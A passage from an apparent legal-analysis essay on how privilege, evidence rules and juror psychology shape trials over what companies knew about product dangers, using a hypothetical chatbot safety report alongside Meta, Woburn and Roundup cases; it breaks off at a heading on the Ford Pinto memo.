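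Neither protection fits an engineering report well. Privilege covers what the tester told a lawyer, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). She would still have to answer questions under oath about how often the chatbot failed. The other protection covers material prepared for litigation, which wouldn't include the simulations if the company ran them to improve its product. Copying a lawyer on the email doesn't change this. In a copyright suit against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the company to reveal entries by an employee who was not a lawyer, even though he had set an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". The court found that he was carrying out a business policy, and neither seeking nor passing on legal advice.

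The strategy doesn't always fail, because a company has a much better claim to secrecy if lawyers commission a study in order to advise on a threatened lawsuit. In a 2014 case about the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, a federal appeals court held that attorney-client privilege covers an internal investigation if legal advice was one of its significant purposes. But judges may lose patience with companies that claim too much. In 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used to mark withheld documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

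Privilege also does not protect a lawyer's advice if the client used it to commit a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, comparable misconduct. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* applied this exception to Meta in October 2025. Meta had handed over four documents and then reclaimed them as privileged. In them, researchers wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised removing findings about teenagers' vulnerability and had tried to block or redesign research on mental health harms. Judge Yvonne Williams assumed that the documents were privileged and rejected the argument that Meta had given up the privilege through its public statements. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she expressly did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta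 replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

Other judges may apply the crime-fraud exception differently. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a California federal judge found that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. The District's highest court left Judge Williams's ruling in place in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's challenge. The ruling could still be wrong under that test.

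In August the Oakland jurors saw staff messages about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta's lawyers had advised the staff to limit the data that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, would see, to reduce his "litigation exposure" (Michigan Public, 2026). The Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that the messages had only recently been unredacted. Mosseri testified that "this is all news to me" (Law360's *'News To Me'*). If that is true, he lacked actual knowledge of whatever the lawyers cut, but the messages gave the states evidence that the company had limited what its executives knew.

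### A privilege for safety reviews

Some companies have argued that their safety reviews should be secret even when no lawyer took part. This idea, called the self-critical analysis privilege, is usually traced to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patient care.

The case for extending the privilege to product tests rests on incentives. Taylor, in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, from the early 1990s, argues that punitive damages discourage testing because plaintiffs must prove that the company knew of the danger. In his example, tests cost 10 and have a 25% chance of cutting accident costs from 300 to 100, an expected saving of 50. But the paper trail from testing raises the chance of paying punitive damages of 100 from zero to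 50%, an expected cost of 50. The company would lose 10 by testing, so it doesn't test, even though testing would make its customers safer.

The result depends on the 50% figure, because testing is worthwhile at any figure below 40%. A company that promptly fixes what it finds should face a much lower risk than that, since it would be hard to accuse of conscious disregard. Taylor replies that a careful company sometimes has good reason to leave a danger in place. For instance, raising the temperature at which children's pajamas catch fire can make them harder to put out once they are burning. Jurors who see an injured child and a memo predicting the injury may punish the company anyway. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld $1 million in punitive damages over a child burned in flammable pajamas. Taylor thinks the most damaging evidence was probably a memo in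 which management wrote that the company was "sitting on somewhat of a powder keg".

Most courts have nevertheless refused the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit declined to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from before an accident. The judges reasoned that companies have other reasons to review safety, including avoiding lawsuits, and rarely expect the results to stay confidential. Courts are also reluctant to create new privileges because each one keeps relevant evidence out of court. Legislatures have been more willing to create them. Some state laws, for example, protect doctors' reviews of one another's work.

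The evidence on either side is thin. Taylor cites anecdotal reports that engineers favor older, time-tested designs, but these don't show that companies cancel tests. He also cites cases in which courts allowed punitive damages because a company had tested too little, so avoiding knowledge is also risky. Courts have mostly assumed that testing would continue. The chatbot company would probably have to hand over its report, and a tester who expects that may write less about headlines.

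### What the judge lets in

Before trial, the company can ask the judge to exclude the report. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters even slightly more or less probable, and the report easily meets that test. But it bears on the head of product's state of mind only if she received it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the judge decides only whether jurors could reasonably find that such a condition was met. The calendar entry and the viewer log would probably be enough. The rule against hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true, wouldn't help the company either, because an employee's statement about her own work can be admitted against her employer.

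Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence isn't unfair just because it damages the company's case. The company might object to the line about a headline, but a judge would probably admit it because it suggests that staff understood the stakes. Judges are warier of sweeping claims. In Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred a former employee from making broad assertions about how Meta decided which documents were privileged, saying that "these are bells that can't be unrung" (MLex (2026)).

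A plaintiff who offers other users' complaints about earlier incidents to prove a defect usually has to show that those incidents were substantially similar to the accident in the case. Courts tend to relax this requirement when the plaintiff uses the incidents only to show that the company had notice of a danger. The number of incidents can mislead jurors who don't know how many products were made. In *Loitz v. Remington Arms* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court found evidence of earlier shotgun explosions insufficient for punitive damages, noting that 94 accidents amounted to about 0.003% of more than 3 million barrels made.

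Suppose the company added the recommended filter a week after the user was harmed. Rule 407 prevents the family from using that change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs, and a later fix is weak proof of earlier fault. The family could still mention the filter if the company claimed that no filter was feasible. California's version of the rule doesn't protect manufacturers against strict liability claims, so jurors might hear about the same fix in Los Angeles state court but not in federal court. Neither version excludes evidence of a filter added before the injury.

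The report's rate comes from simulated conversations, so the family would probably want an expert to explain what it implies for real ones. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges must check that an expert's method is reliable, for example by asking whether anyone has tested it and what its error rate is. The company would argue that simulated users differ from real ones. It might add that three failures are too few to support a firm estimate of 600 harmful replies a month, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000, or roughly 120 to 1,750 harmful replies a month.

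Many judges used to leave such disputes to the jury. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has required the side offering the expert to show the judge that the opinion is more likely than not reliable. According to Furman, the committee made the change because many courts had been treating the requirements for admission as questions of how much weight the evidence deserved. An expert who gave the full range and defended the simulations should still pass. State courts apply their own tests. In September 2025 Judge Kuhl let the plaintiffs' experts testify in the Los Angeles social media cases, over the companies' objection that they were unreliable (Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025)). Stricter review helps only if judges can assess the science, and Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, warn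 that judges might not effectively tell sound expert testimony from unsound.

The family might instead have an AI model label harmful replies in the company's real chat logs, and offer the count through a technician who knows only how to start the program. Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover this. A proposed Rule 707 would require such AI output to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion, but after public comment, the evidence rules committee declined in May 2026 to recommend it. The committee's redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, with exceptions for other proof such as convincing validation tests.

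In June the body that supervises the committee sent the proposed rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Even if the committee revives the rule, its earliest date is more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

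### A few pages out of millions

By the time the trial starts, lawyers may have cut a million pages to a few hundred exhibits, which aren't a representative sample. If the chatbot company ran 40 tests and two went badly, the family will show jurors those two, and the company has to decide how much of the trial to use on the other 38. Companies complain that this selection strips research of its context. A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" outside the company, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

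Missing evidence can also mislead jurors, who usually don't learn what the judge excluded or what the company withheld as privileged. If the tester's report is the last document they see about crisis replies, they may conclude that everyone ignored it, even if managers discussed it for weeks with the company's lawyers. They may also conclude from a thin file that nobody warned the company, when its lawyers may have kept the warnings out of evidence. Privilege and Rule 407 mostly remove evidence that plaintiffs want, but plaintiffs can choose the most damaging pages from what remains. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

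Jurors may also have to use a document for one purpose and ignore it for another. Suppose 40 users had complained to the support inbox about cruel replies from the chatbot. The judge might admit these messages to show that the company had notice, but not to prove that the chatbot sent such replies. If either side asks, the judge must explain this limit to the jury. The distinction makes sense in law, but it is hard for jurors to apply because a warning seems to matter more if it was true.

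Experiments suggest that jurors often fail to use evidence only for the purpose the judge allows. Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks, in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions* (1985), told mock jurors in criminal cases to use a defendant's earlier convictions only to judge his credibility as a witness. The earlier convictions barely changed how credible the jurors found him, but made them more likely to convict, especially when the earlier crime was the same as the one on trial. Judges in Landsman and Rakos's experiment had similar trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence.

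These studies involve criminal records or evidence that people should ignore completely, so they are only a rough guide to how jurors treat complaints admitted to show notice. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of instructions to disregard evidence and found that the evidence still shifted verdicts, but that jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason for excluding it. A judge in the chatbot case could therefore explain, when stating the limit, that nobody has checked whether the 40 complaints are accurate, and that jurors may use them only as evidence of what the company had the chance to read.

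## How jurors weigh conflicting experts, and what helps them

When the two sides' experts disagree, jurors have to choose between people who know far more than they do. In the chatbot case, the family's expert might say that 10,000 simulated conversations are a good guide to real ones, while the company's expert calls them almost worthless. Learned Hand pointed out in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to answer the question themselves, but jurors need that same knowledge to tell which expert is right. Hans and Saks note that judges face this problem too.

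Researchers who study real trials mostly conclude that juries cope well with scientific evidence, but in experiments jurors often miss serious flaws in it.

### What happens in real trials

The judges in Kalven and Zeisel's study agreed with the jury in 78% of civil trials. According to Hans, Kalven and Zeisel and two later research teams all found that judges and juries disagreed about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. If jurors often failed to follow technical evidence, there should be more disagreement in complex trials. Most disagreements came in cases where the evidence could justify either verdict.

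This is good evidence that juries don't just guess in complex trials, although a judge and jury could make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident expert who is wrong. One of the later studies covered only criminal trials, which rarely involve disputes similar to one about chatbot tests.

The 50 civil trials that researchers recorded in Arizona provide more direct evidence. Arizona jurors may submit written questions for witnesses, and in these trials they put 257 questions to experts. Only about 15 of these (5.8%) concerned an expert's credentials or experience. A third concerned causation, and others asked how the expert had reached a conclusion. Shari Diamond, who led the study, concluded that jurors were mostly thinking about the substance of the testimony. The questions may overstate how much the typical juror did so, since the most engaged jurors probably asked most of them.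 However, the recorded deliberations also support her conclusion. The jurors with the best understanding of the evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence.

Richard Lempert reviewed 13 long or technically difficult trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, including cases about water pollution, asbestos and junk bonds. He rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as hard to defend. He also found that juries usually understood enough to decide rationally even when they missed some of the science. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and the ratings rest on one scholar's judgment.

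Lempert blamed the weaker verdicts largely on lawyers and judges. In one trial, several workers with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defense called nobody to explain that its course varies from person to person. The jurors followed this incomplete evidence and set damages for every worker as if each would become as ill as the sickest one.

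### What jurors miss in experiments

In a 1996 experiment by Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel, mock jurors watched a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made a man ill. The researchers varied how complex an expert's testimony was and how impressive his credentials were. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive when his testimony was complex, but made little difference when it was simple. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) describe related findings that mock jurors who hear difficult language are less likely to notice flaws in a study, and pay more attention to an expert's fee and how often the expert testifies.

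Many people also lack the background to spot a flawed study. In a survey that Hans cites, 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group, a comparison group that doesn't receive the treatment. In a mock trial by Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009), some participants heard an expert describe a sound study, while others heard about a version that lacked a control group, mixed up two possible causes or let the experimenter's expectations affect the results. Participants rated the study lower only when it lacked a control group, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

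Opposing experts may not help jurors tell good research from bad. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave community members a case summary in which a defense expert presented either high-quality or low-quality research, and some participants also heard from an opposing expert. The opposing expert made participants more skeptical of the defense expert regardless of the quality of the research.

If jurors respond to two conflicting experts by discounting both, the plaintiff loses, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and evenly balanced evidence doesn't meet it. The chatbot company might therefore need only an expert who can create doubt about the simulations, even if that expert's own analysis is poor.

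Experts who criticize a method in general terms have had mixed results. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) found that a defense expert could neutralize fingerprint evidence by saying the print was too poor to judge or excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed error rates in fingerprint work had less effect. But in a later experiment on firearms evidence, a defense witness who described research on the method's limits reduced the impact of the prosecution examiner's testimony.

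Even jurors who can tell strong evidence from weak may not act on the difference. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect those ratings.

### How both can be right

Studies of real trials measure whether the final verdict was reasonable, while experiments typically test whether jurors noticed one particular flaw. A jury can miss the flaw and still reach a sensible verdict if other evidence supports it. Real trials are also mostly easier than the ones experimenters design. A jury that decided every ordinary case correctly but tossed a coin in the hardest tenth would be right 95% of the time, and researchers who looked at a broad sample of trials would find little wrong. A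 dispute over what a company's test results implied is more likely than a typical road accident case to fall in that hardest tenth.

Salerno and colleagues tested cross-examination and deliberation, two kinds of help that jurors in real trials get but mock jurors often lack. They put 192 students on 32 six-person juries, which listened to a recorded trial about PCBs and colon cancer. One expert relied on a sound study of rats. The other relied on a study that had no control group, dosed the animals unrealistically and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers switched which side had the better study, so jurors couldn't do well just by favoring plaintiffs or companies. Every jury heard lawyers attack the experts over their credentials and fees, and half also heard a cross-examination that exposed the weak study's flaws.

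Cross-examination that pointed out the flaws in one expert's study made individual jurors more confident in the verdict that the other, sound study supported, and it made deliberation more useful. Before deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts' credibility almost equally, at 4.52 and 4.45 on a six-point scale. Afterwards, they rated the expert with the sound study 5.07 and the other 3.52. Among jurors who heard only attacks on credentials and fees, those who don't much enjoy difficult thinking became slightly less accurate during deliberation, although that result could be due to chance.

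Jurors therefore seem better at using a flaw someone points out than at finding one themselves. In a real trial, lawyers have a strong incentive to find the flaws, so a jury's competence depends partly on the lawyers' competence. This fits the asbestos trial Lempert described, in which the defense never corrected the misleading impression.

However, 19 of the experiment's 32 juries either chose the verdict that the weak study supported or failed to agree within half an hour. Jurors who favored the sound study persuaded others more easily when they brought up the experts' credentials and fees as well as the science. The participants were students with an average age of 19. An earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues, also with students, found that cross-examination did not help jurors judge a study's quality.

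### Woburn: a verdict that the questions undid

In the 1980s, eight families sued several companies over polluted water in Woburn, Massachusetts, where some of their children had developed leukemia. The case, *Anderson v. W.R. Grace*, is the subject of Jonathan Harr's book *A Civil Action*. The families said that the chemical company W.R. Grace and Beatrice Foods, which owned a tannery, had let industrial solvents seep into two town wells. The judge split the trial into stages, so jurors would consider the children's illnesses only if they first found that a company's chemicals had reached the wells.

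The jurors listened to conflicting experts on groundwater for months. The verdict form then asked them, among other things, for the dates when each company's chemicals had contributed substantially to the pollution. They didn't understand one of the questions and asked the judge to explain it. According to Hans, the judge's explanation was confusing too, so they settled on their own, incorrect interpretation and gave answers that contradicted each other. They cleared Beatrice and found against Grace, but the judge threw out the verdict against Grace and ordered a new trial. Grace settled for a reported $8 million, and no jury decided whether the chemicals had caused the leukemia.

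The same mistake is easy to make in a trial about corporate knowledge, because it often matters when a company learned of a danger. Suppose jurors in the chatbot case had to write on the verdict form the earliest date on which the company knew that the chatbot's replies could cause serious harm. They would have to choose between the day the tester finished her simulations, the day of the meeting on the head of product's calendar and the day somebody multiplied 0.03% by 2 million. They might agree that the company knew in time but not agree on a date. It would be simpler to ask them whether the company knew before the day the user was harmed.

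### Roundup: similar science, different verdicts

Thousands of people have sued Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, claiming its weedkiller Roundup gave them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. They allege that Monsanto learned of the danger and failed to warn them. To decide whether the company knew of a cancer risk, jurors first have to decide whether there was one. Experts have given them conflicting interpretations of experiments on rodents, studies of people with and without the disease, and analyses that combine earlier studies.

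Scientific bodies disagree as well. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, as "probably carcinogenic". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. The two agencies asked slightly different questions, since the international agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the EPA considered the doses people might realistically receive.

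Juries have also split over Roundup. In 2019 a federal jury in California found that it had probably caused Edwin Hardeman's lymphoma. The judge thought Monsanto's approach to safety had been reprehensible, but wrote that there was "credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate". Other juries have found for the company. By October 2026 Bayer said it had secured favorable outcomes in 17 of the last 25 trials, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026).

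The juries could have reached these different verdicts without any of them misunderstanding the science. Plaintiffs used Roundup for different lengths of time, had different medical histories and sometimes called different experts. A verdict also doesn't show how close a jury found the question. If one jury thinks there is a 51% chance that Roundup caused a plaintiff's cancer and another thinks there is a 49% chance, they will return opposite verdicts despite almost agreeing. Competent juries should be expected to reach different verdicts when the evidence is nearly balanced.

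The US Supreme Court has since taken the main warning claim away from juries. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, won more than $1 million from a Missouri jury that agreed the label should have carried a cancer warning. The same jury found for Monsanto on his design defect and negligence claims, according to the case summary from Supreme Court Oral Arguments (2026), a podcast of the Court's hearings.

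In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to reverse the decision in Durnell's favor. Federal law requires pesticide manufacturers to use the EPA-approved label and forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Because a verdict for Durnell would in effect have required a cancer warning that the EPA had not approved, federal law overrode his claim.

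The Court ruled that Congress had given the EPA the decision about the label. It did not find that Roundup is safe or that Monsanto knew of no danger. People who think juries are bad at science may welcome the ruling, since an agency with its own scientists can review far more evidence than a jury hears. But an agency can also make mistakes. A federal appeals court had thrown out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, and the EPA is now reviewing the chemical's safety again.

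Some claims may survive the Supreme Court's ruling. In October 2026 a St. Louis jury unanimously rejected three women's claims that Roundup was defectively designed and that Monsanto had been negligent in selling it. Bayer thinks the ruling blocks those claims too, but plaintiffs' lawyers disagree (Knauth's *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling* (2026)). On November 20 a Missouri court approved a settlement in which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades (Associated Press' *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (2026)), so many of the remaining claims will probably never reach a jury.

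### One test result, several numbers

Using the same test, the chatbot company's lawyer could tell jurors that 0.03% of simulated crisis conversations produced a harmful reply, and the family's lawyer could say 3 in 10,000, or 600 a month.

Most research on how people react to such figures comes from medicine. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on how people respond to a single probability. They found strong evidence that a risk seems about as large when written as a percentage as when written as a rate such as "3 in 10,000". They also found strong evidence that a risk seems larger when written as "1 in X", although several experiments did not find this effect. The family's lawyer might therefore do better with "about 1 in 3,300" than with "3 in 10,000".

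Very small risks may be an exception to the first finding. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,520 people in the UK about how to describe the chance of dying from the disease, which was well under 0.1% for many people. A frequency out of 10,000 made the risk seem higher than a percentage did, though the effects were generally small, and they recommended giving both for balance. An older review, *Evidence-based risk communication*, found the evidence on frequencies and percentages inconclusive. On balance, "3 in 10,000" probably sounds about as bad as "0.03%" or slightly worse.

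The same effect probably explains a finding about DNA evidence that seems to point the other way. Experts often tell jurors the chance that a randomly chosen person's DNA would match the sample from the crime scene. According to Hans, people find a match more impressive when this chance is written as 0.001 than as 1 in 1,000. "1 in 1,000" likely makes it easier to imagine the one innocent person who would match, which makes the DNA evidence seem weaker. In the chatbot case, "3 in 10,000" may make it easier to imagine three people in crisis, which makes the product seem more dangerous.

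"600 a month" is harder to judge because it leaves out how many conversations went well. Ancker and colleagues report that people perceive a risk differently when a chart shows only the people affected. A bare count of harmful replies probably has a similar effect, making the risk seem larger. The count isn't misleading, though, because a company deciding whether to build a filter needs to know how many people it might harm, while a user who wants to know how risky a conversation is needs the rate. Hearing both numbers together, as 600 harmful replies in 2 million conversations, would help jurors most.

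Lawyers can also choose how to describe a difference. If the filter would stop two of every three harmful replies, the family's lawyer would say it cuts harmful replies by two-thirds, and the company's lawyer would say it lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 studies and found that relative differences, like the two-thirds figure, influence people more than absolute ones.

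People who are comfortable with numbers are less affected by whether a risk is stated as a frequency or a percentage. Ellen Peters and colleagues (2006) told some participants that 10 out of 100 patients similar to a particular psychiatric patient would become violent, and told others that 10% would. The wording made more difference to participants with weaker number skills. A lawyer can reduce this problem by telling jurors that 3 in 10,000 and 0.03% are the same rate.

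Jurors can also draw the wrong conclusion from a number they understand. If 1% of people would match a DNA sample, about 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 would match, so a match alone does little to identify which of them left the sample. Researchers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for concluding from the 1% figure that a defendant who matches is 99% likely to be guilty. The opposite error is to ignore the match because so many others share it, when it still rules out 99% of the city. Jurors should combine the match with the other evidence.

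Jurors could make a similar mistake in the chatbot company's favor by reasoning that if only 0.03% of conversations go wrong, there is a 99.97% chance that this user's conversation went well. But if the chat log contains a harmful reply, the overall rate is irrelevant to whether this conversation went wrong. If the log is missing, the low rate supports the company's case, but evidence against the company also counts, such as a message in which the user told his sister what the chatbot had said.

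### Helping ordinary jurors

Many courts still expect jurors to listen in silence for weeks and learn the relevant law at the end. In 1993 the Arizona judge Michael Dann argued that this is a poor way to teach people. He proposed letting jurors take notes, question witnesses and hear about the law at the start, and he later pioneered such practices in Arizona.

Dann, Hans and colleagues tested several of these ideas with 480 mock jurors. The jurors watched a one-hour video of a trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA, which can be recovered from hair. Some jurors could take notes, some could ask follow-up questions, some had notebooks containing the experts' slides and a glossary, and some had a checklist to guide their decision.

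Taking notes did not improve understanding in this experiment, although Hans reports that it often helps in other studies. The video lasted only an hour, so jurors may have remembered enough of it without notes. Taking notes takes little effort and is likely to help more in a trial that lasts for weeks.

Juror questions also brought no measurable gain in the experiment. In an earlier field study, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod arranged for some real trials in 33 states to allow them. The jurors felt asking questions had cleared up some of their doubts, and the researchers found no serious harm. Jurors may feel better informed without understanding more, but the Arizona questions show that they ask about matters lawyers have left unclear. If a juror in the chatbot case asked how the simulated users differed from real ones, both sides would learn that they needed to explain the difference better.

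Jurors who had notebooks and checklists understood the evidence better. This is probably because they could consult a glossary and a copy of the slides when they disagreed about what an expert said. A checklist also breaks a hard decision into smaller steps. In the chatbot case, jurors might use one to decide whether the simulations resembled real conversations, how precise the estimate of 600 harmful replies was and how often such a reply leads to injury.

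Judges have traditionally told jurors not to discuss a case until the trial is over, for fear that they will make up their minds too soon. Arizona lets civil jurors discuss the evidence during the trial, as long as all of them are present. Diamond and her colleagues compared juries that were allowed to do this with juries that had to wait. Early discussion appeared to help jurors clarify testimony and correct one another's memories, and there was little sign that it made them decide prematurely. But the benefits were modest, and jurors sometimes broke the rule by discussing the case when others were absent.

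Deliberation also helps. In the DNA experiment, jurors with less formal education understood less before deliberating and gained the most from it. Larger juries have an advantage in deliberation because they are less likely to depend on one or two members who understand the evidence. If 60% of adults understand control groups, a randomly chosen jury of six would include three or four people who do, on average, and a jury of 12 would include about seven. The chance of including nobody who does is about 0.4% for the smaller jury and close to zero for the larger one.

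A tutorial could teach jurors the basics before the experts begin to disagree. Judges in patent cases often receive one, usually arranged by the parties. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, made a video explaining the patent system to jurors. A small study found that the video greatly increased jurors' knowledge, but some patent lawyers complained that it favored patent holders by presenting the patent office's point of view. A tutorial on AI testing would probably cause similar arguments. The two sides might agree on how to explain a failure rate, but not on whether simulated conversations are a sound way to measure one.

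Experts can also present their evidence better. The review *Evidence-based risk communication* found that visual aids improve patients' understanding of probabilities, and Hans and her colleagues recommend tables that show jurors how to combine probabilities. Diamond suggested that opposing experts testify one after the other, since jurors may otherwise have to compare explanations they heard weeks apart. This seems sensible, but it conflicts with the usual order of a trial, in which each side presents its whole case in turn.

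Researchers have done little work on verdict forms. Avani Mehta Sood surveyed judges, lawyers and others involved in criminal trials, and most thought that specific questions would help jurors apply the law better than a single question about guilt. Some worry that detailed questions shift power from the jury to the judge who writes them. The success of the checklist suggests that breaking down a decision can improve it, but in Woburn one unclear question did a lot of damage. A judge could reduce the risk of unclear questions by asking a few people unfamiliar with the case to fill in a draft and explain what they think each question means.

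### Bringing in more expertise

The Federal Rules of Evidence let judges appoint their own experts. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists to review the research. Two years later the panel reported finding no convincing link between the implants and the diseases at issue. Such appointments are uncommon. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, only about one in five federal judges had ever made one.

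A court-appointed expert is appealing because neither side has chosen or coached the person, but jurors may treat the neutral expert's opinion as the answer. If scientists are divided, as they are over glyphosate, the choice of expert could decide the case. In the chatbot case, the judge would also struggle to find someone who understands the tests but has never worked for an AI company or publicly criticized one. Appointing a small panel would reduce the influence of any one person's views, but it would cost more.

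Another option is a special jury of people with relevant education or experience. Special juries were used in England and the United States for many years before falling out of favor, and the US Constitution does not appear to forbid them. The strongest argument for them is that better-educated people generally understand scientific evidence better. But many lawyers avoid jurors who know the field because they fear one of them will dominate the discussion. The questionnaire in Hardeman's case asked whether jurors or people close to them had experience in epidemiology, statistics or toxicology, so the parties would know who did.

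Knowledge does not protect people from bias, however. In a classic experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter crime and one suggesting that they don't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and the groups disagreed more after reading both. In research on climate change, people who knew more about science interpreted the evidence in a more biased way than those who knew less. A jury of software engineers might understand the chatbot tests perfectly and still sympathize too much with the people who ran them.

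Hans prefers ordinary juries with varied members, partly because more diverse mock juries discuss evidence more thoroughly. She suggests asking potential jurors how they feel about science, which Hardeman's questionnaire did not do. In the DNA experiment, jurors who worried about the dangers of science understood the evidence less well, while general enthusiasm for science made no difference.

The last alternative is to let a judge decide the case alone, as would happen in most other countries. Judges have more experience of expert witnesses than jurors do, but few have scientific training. One federal appeals judge admitted in 1995 that judges were "largely untrained in science" but still had to resolve disputes among respected scientists. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a case involving a study that was sound or had one of several flaws. The flaws had little effect on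 whether the judges would have let jurors hear about the study. Judges also use many of the same mental shortcuts as other people and are prone to hindsight bias.

The main advantage of a judge is that an appeal court can see whether the judge misread a study, because a federal judge who decides a case without a jury must state findings of fact and legal conclusions. Jurors don't explain their verdicts. If the jury in the chatbot case confused the failure rate with the chance that the company was responsible, the mistake would probably go undiscovered unless it led to contradictory answers on the verdict form.

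## How jurors read a company's own documents

Anyone can understand the tester's remark that the company was "one bad night away from a headline", but few jurors can say whether an estimate of 120 to 1,750 harmful replies a month is precise or vague. She also wrote the remark before there was a lawsuit, so neither side paid her to say it. Jurors therefore have good reasons to take a company's own documents seriously, but such documents are easy to misread. For example, most people who know the Ford Pinto memo misunderstand what it was.

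### Why a memo is easier to use than a statistic

In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the story model of jury reasoning. In this model, jurors build a story about what happened instead of keeping a running score for each side. They draw on the evidence, their knowledge of similar events and their sense of what a complete story needs, such as a motive. When the judge explains the possible verdicts, they choose the one that best fits their story. They are more confident if the story covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no strong rival.

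Pennington and Hastie showed people from a jury pool a three-hour film of a murder trial in which the defendant had stabbed another man after a quarrel in a bar. When participants explained their verdicts, about 45% of the events they mentioned were ones no witness had described, often what somebody had wanted or intended. Participants who chose murder had added different events from those who chose self-defense.

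In a later experiment, students considered the same case, with each side's evidence arranged either in the order the events happened or in the order the witnesses testified. The conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 31% when only the defense's did, and about 60% when both sides used the same arrangement. The content was the same each time, so the ease of building a story must have changed the verdicts.

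Everyone in that case agreed who held the knife, and they mainly disputed what he intended. In a dispute over corporate knowledge, jurors must also work out what people knew and why they acted as they did. The model therefore probably applies, although a product trial can last for months and involve dozens of people.

In the chatbot case, an expert can tell jurors how often the chatbot fails, but the family's lawyer can use the company's documents to connect the failures to people and dates. The tester sent her report in March, the head of product had it open for 11 minutes, and the company released the chatbot in April without the filter. The documents don't show why the head of product left the filter out, so jurors will probably supply a reason themselves, most likely money.

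The company's lawyers might fairly respond that three failures are too few for a reliable estimate, but that would not give jurors an alternative to the family's story. The lawyers would do better to explain what the head of product did after she closed the report. Perhaps she learned that the filter also blocked one good conversation in ten and asked the engineers for a better filter.

### What the Pinto memo was

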